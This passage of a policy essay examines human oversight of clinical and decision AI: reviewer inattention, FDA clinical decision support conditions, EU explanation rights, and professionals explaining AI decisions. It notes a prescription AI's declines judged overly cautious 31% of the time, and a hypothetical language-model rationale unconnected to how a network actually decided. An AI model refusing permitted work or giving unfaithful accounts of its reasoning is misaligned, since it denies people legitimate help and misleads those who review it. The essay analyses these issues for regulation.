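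Reviewers may also pay less attention as the AI improves. If 96% of its choices are acceptable, a physician approves 24 prescriptions for each one she should question, and approving is usually the quickest response. Less careful review would make the AI's record look better just as the state decides whether to loosen supervision. The self-rated experts in the finance experiment, by contrast, accepted less advice over time, perhaps because ignoring it was easier. The state could measure attention by adding prescriptions with known faults to the physicians' queue, while making sure that none reached a patient.

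Updates can also make a system's track record out of date, as they do for hurricane models. When Doctronic's AI declined to renew a prescription, reviewing physicians considered it overly cautious 31% of the time. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more. If the AI also approved exactly the cases where physicians found it too cautious, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81% of requests, and patients would benefit. But no adjustment is that precise. A system that approves more borderline cases will probably also approve some that it used to decline correctly, and its earlier approvals contain no evidence about those cases.

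Sending every update back to the first stage would discourage companies from fixing known faults. A reasonable compromise would be to run the new version on old cases, have physicians review every decision that changed, and restore full review of new patients for a period that depends on how much had changed. Any amendment to Nolla's plan needs the written approval of all parties, so the state could require this process before approving one.

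## Laws that require a basis the professional can examine

Utah relaxes its rules for one company at a time. US federal law has a general rule for software that advises clinicians, which exempts a product from regulation partly based on whether clinicians can examine the basis for its advice. This is a justification requirement, a rule that a recommendation must come with a basis the user or the affected person can examine. The European Union also has justification requirements, some of which protect the person a decision affects.

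The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a program that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as one. In December 2016, Congress removed some of these programs from the definition of a device. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software for clinicians is exempt if it meets four conditions, one of which is that clinicians can review the basis for its advice. Software that doesn't meet all four is still legal, so the law doesn't force any AI to give reasons, but the FDA can require the developer to get clearance or approval before selling it.

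### The four conditions in 2026

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the conditions. It replaced a 2022 version on January 6, 2026, and the FDA reissued it on January 29. The guidance is not binding, but it tells developers which products the agency intends to regulate. To be exempt, software must meet all four conditions:

- **Inputs:** It must not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as the continuous readings of a glucose monitor.
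- **Medical information:** It must work with information such as symptoms, test results and published studies. The FDA expects accepted sources to support the relevance of this information to the patient's care.
- **Recommendations:** It must advise a health professional without replacing or directing the professional's judgment. A ranked list of treatments qualifies.
- **Independent review:** It must be intended to let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on them.

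The condition on inputs rules out much of the AI that has outperformed doctors in experiments. The networks that classified eardrums and rashes would fail it no matter how good their explanations were. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, but software that analyzes the scan itself is a device.

To meet the condition on independent review, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag anything missing or unexpected.

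Software for urgent decisions can't meet this condition, because the FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it says increases when people must act quickly.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives only one answer. The FDA still considers that such software fails the condition on recommendations because it directs the professional's judgment. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three conditions. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the agency now considers urgency only under the condition on independent review. It previously considered urgency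 under the condition on recommendations as well.

The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for revisions of this size (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). The agency's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation."

### A product that passes and one that fails

The FDA's own examples include a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs and an alarm that detects life-threatening conditions such as sepsis.

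| Condition | Chemotherapy ranking | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Passes: uses the diagnosis and demographics in the patient's record | Passes: uses medical information about the patient |
| Medical information | Passes: compares the patient with published clinical studies | Passes |
| Recommendations | Passes: offers a ranked list of approved drugs | Fails: gives a specific diagnosis |
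| Independent review | Passes: shows the studies and how it ranked the drugs | Fails: the decision is too urgent |

The chemotherapy program gives the oncologist the full reports of the studies behind its ranking. It also summarizes the strength of each study, including how many patients it had and whether researchers assigned treatments at random, and shows which studies best match her patient. If her patient has kidney disease and the main trial of the top-ranked drug excluded people with that condition, she can learn this from the report and choose another drug.

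Even with a better explanation, the sepsis alarm would not be exempt, because professionals would not have time to read the explanation. The leniency toward software that gives a single answer doesn't exempt the alarm either, since it applies only to software whose basis professionals can independently review.

Urgency can change how the FDA treats a program, as another of its examples shows. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test qualifies for the leniency. If it predicts events in the next 24 hours, the FDA intends to regulate it as a device, even if it shows the same basis. The long-term version would also lose the leniency if it used genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established.

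### Patterns the professional cannot assess

The chemotherapy program is easy to review because it relies on studies that oncologists already know how to read. Suppose instead that a neural network ranks the drugs better than oncologists do, using 300 items from the patient's record. Each item is ordinary medical information, such as age or potassium level, but the network combines them in ways no oncologist would recognize.

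The developer of a neural network that recommends drugs to oncologists could list its inputs, describe its training data and report how well it performed in clinical studies. An oncologist would then know the network's track record, but not why it chose a particular drug for a patient.

It is unclear whether the FDA would exempt such a network. The agency accepts AI as a method that developers can describe, and lets them meet the condition in other ways if professionals can still review the basis. It also says that recommendations should rest on information whose meaning the professional can understand independently. The network meets that standard if the standard applies to each item of information separately, but probably not if it applies to the combination.

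A developer might add a rationale written by a language model, citing real guidelines and studies to support whatever the network recommends. If the rationale was unrelated to how the network chose the drug, it would arguably not be the "basis" the law refers to. But the FDA doesn't review exempt software before sale, so it might never find out. The exemption also depends on what the software is intended to enable, not on what clinicians do with it. An oncologist could find the rationale convincing and learn nothing about whether to accept the recommendation, much as written rationales made MIT Solve's screeners reject more proposals without choosing better ones.

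The FDA's guidance partly addresses this. Developers must still adequately explain the basis for their software's recommendations if the software is complex or secret, and some may need usability tests to find out whether professionals can review that basis. Such tests could be very informative if they included wrong recommendations and measured how often professionals rejected them, but the FDA does not specify that they should. The government can also withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

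An opaque neural network can still be sold as a regulated device. The developer must then satisfy the FDA that it is safe and effective, but the clinician does not have to be able to follow its reasoning. This is sensible, because someone should check the software's performance if its users cannot check its advice.

Critics of the 2022 guidance thought it subjected too much software to device regulation. McCarty writes in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* (2026) that it "set a dismal record for pushback." According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had held back innovation by imposing conditions with no clear grounding in the statute. Their argument concerns how much the agency may demand and leaves open how a clinician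 could review a pattern she can't recognize.

Developers could try to give an opaque network a basis that clinicians can check. The network would rank the drugs, and a separate program would match each one to guidelines and trials, much as Kim and Lee used one model to solve math problems and another to explain the solutions. The oncologist could then confirm that every drug on the list was reasonable, but not that the network had ranked them correctly, and the ranking might be its only advantage over her.

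The exemption also requires that the software not be intended for professionals to rely on primarily. But an expert can do better than a strong AI alone only by accepting nearly all of its correct recommendations, which means relying on it heavily.

The FDA could reply that it has not reviewed the accuracy of exempt software, so clinicians have good reason to put their own judgment first. This argument is persuasive when nobody knows how good the software is, but less so once careful studies have found that the software does better than the clinicians using it.

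### Explanations owed to the person affected

A doctor who examines the basis for a recommendation can reject the recommendation. People who are refused a loan or a job can't overrule the decision themselves, but an explanation may help them contest it or succeed next time.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI systems. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, it applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization using the AI must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to show that the decision was right.

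The right under Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes AI used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Most medical AI counts as high-risk under EU product law instead, so patients would usually have no claim under Article 86.

It is unclear when people can start using this right. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act and postponed many of its rules on high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable, and December 2, 2027 as the new date for the Annex III rules. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk.

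The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Someone refused a loan by such a system might therefore be unable to use Article 86 even after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities still have to comply by August 2, 2030.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy.

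The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

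The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible story about credit scores in general would not be enough. The court's suggestion is also practical for opaque systems. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have received the loan if her monthly income had been €200 higher. An authority could check this by running the system again with the higher income, without understanding how the network works.

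Even a true statement of this kind leaves a lot out. Perhaps the applicant would also have received the loan if she had lived in a different postcode, which would be much more embarrassing for the lender. With dozens of inputs, many changes could reverse the result, and the lender may be able to choose which one to mention. The statement also doesn't show that the lender was right to expect her not to repay.

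### Professionals who must explain decisions they cannot change

In many workplaces, the affected person hears the explanation from a professional who didn't make the decision. For *‘Let Me Explain’* (2025), Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić observed three groups of such professionals: loan consultants at a German bank (about 31 days), seed sorters at a plant-breeding company (about 170 days) and recruiters at a consumer goods firm (about 180 days). They also interviewed the professionals and the people they served.

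In all three workplaces, AI made decisions that the professionals used to make and now could not easily overturn. They still had to explain these decisions to loan customers, the managers who shipped the seed, or the managers who interviewed job candidates. The AI supplied reasons, graphs or scores, but the professionals often found these hard to understand. Mayer and colleagues identified four ways the professionals responded.

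| Practice | What the professional does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Hides the AI's output and gives familiar reasons | A loan consultant blames new income thresholds |
| Showcasing | Presents the AI's output as objective evidence | A recruiter cites a candidate's "super good AI score" |
| Enhancing | Combines the output with new expertise | A seed sorter explains what an image may mean for growth |
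| Calibrating | Has the output redesigned to suit its audience | Recruiters add comparisons with current employees |

Loan consultants hid the AI from customers because they feared customers would otherwise see no need for a consultant. The system gave the consultants a page of reasons for each rejection, but they kept the screen turned away and sometimes made up reasons of their own. One said it was convenient to blame inflation or currency markets, since the customer had no way of knowing. Another told a customer he must have a negative entry in his credit history. The customer said he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted, and the customer gave up.

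Customers rarely challenged such explanations and could try another bank, so the consultants had little reason to improve them. If a customer had requested an explanation under the GDPR, reasons like these would probably not have met the court's standard, because they did not describe what the system had done. The bank had given its professionals a basis to examine, but this did not ensure that they shared it with customers.

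Seed sorters also began by masking, blaming the color or size of the seeds when the AI rejected a batch, even if they didn't know its reasons. But the managers complained that "color" didn't help them decide which country each batch would suit. The sorters then studied the AI's images and learned, for example, that uneven chlorophyll levels could mean uneven germination. They also ran small projects to compare features in the images with how the seeds grew.

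Recruiters, by contrast, showcased the AI's numbers from the start. Senior managers had often dismissed the recruiters' judgment, so the recruiters welcomed numbers that seemed more objective. This worked until managers began asking what the numbers meant, such as whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters then spent four months with the AI's developers designing a new report. It compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions about the candidate's weaker traits.

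Mayer and colleagues conclude that professionals hide the AI when clients value the professionals' own expertise and show it when clients do not. They also conclude that regular contact with clients leads professionals to improve their explanations. All three cases fit these conclusions, but only the bank lacked regular contact, and it differed from the other workplaces in many other ways. For example, the bank's customers were members of the public, while the other two groups explained decisions to colleagues.

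The study measured whether people accepted the decisions, not whether the decisions were right. Managers liked the recruiters' new report and used it when choosing candidates. But the recruiters had chosen the comparison groups and written the descriptions themselves, then presented the result as neutral data. One manager argued for hiring a candidate partly because she had the highest AI score, though the study doesn't show that this score predicted good work.

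There is a better case for accepting the seed sorters' explanations because people can eventually see whether the seeds grow. One sorter said he sometimes disagreed with the AI and later heard from buyers that the seed was good. The bank got no such feedback on the applicants it rejected. Even good feedback doesn't guarantee that people will use explanations fairly. Managers also used the sorters' explanations to reject buyers' complaints, and the researchers did not check whether those complaints were justified.

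### Whether the requirements improve decisions

No study seems to have measured how requiring a justification affects decisions. Experiments on explanations come closest, but they test the effect of seeing reasons, not of a law that requires them. A legal duty could also change what developers build, how carefully professionals record their decisions and how often people appeal. Mayer and colleagues had no comparison group without a duty to explain, and the professionals they studied could not change the decisions.

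An experiment could test at least part of the US rule. Researchers could give oncologists a set of drug rankings, some seriously wrong, and give half of the oncologists, chosen at random, the material the FDA recommends. If the material enables independent review, those who receive it should reject more of the wrong rankings without rejecting more of the right ones.

In Europe, researchers could compare lenders whose systems fall under Article 86 with lenders whose older systems do not. They could count how often people ask for explanations and how often lenders reverse decisions. The comparison would be imperfect because lenders choose when to redesign their systems, and those that redesign them early may differ in other ways.

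Neither study would measure how the exemption affects which products developers build. Suppose a developer can make an opaque system that is right 90% of the time, but chooses a simpler one that is right 85% of the time because it qualifies for the exemption. In 1,000 cases, the simpler system makes 150 errors instead of 100. To match the opaque system alone, clinicians using the simpler one must correct at least 50 more errors than they introduce.

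To make up for the less accurate software, clinicians who correct 60 of its 150 errors must turn no more than 10 of its 850 right recommendations, or about 1.2%, into wrong decisions. The ear doctors rejected about 8% of their network's correct labels. Clinicians with a basis they could examine might well do better than that, and they might catch the most dangerous errors. But the requirement would have to make them much more selective about which recommendations they reject just to reach 1.2%.
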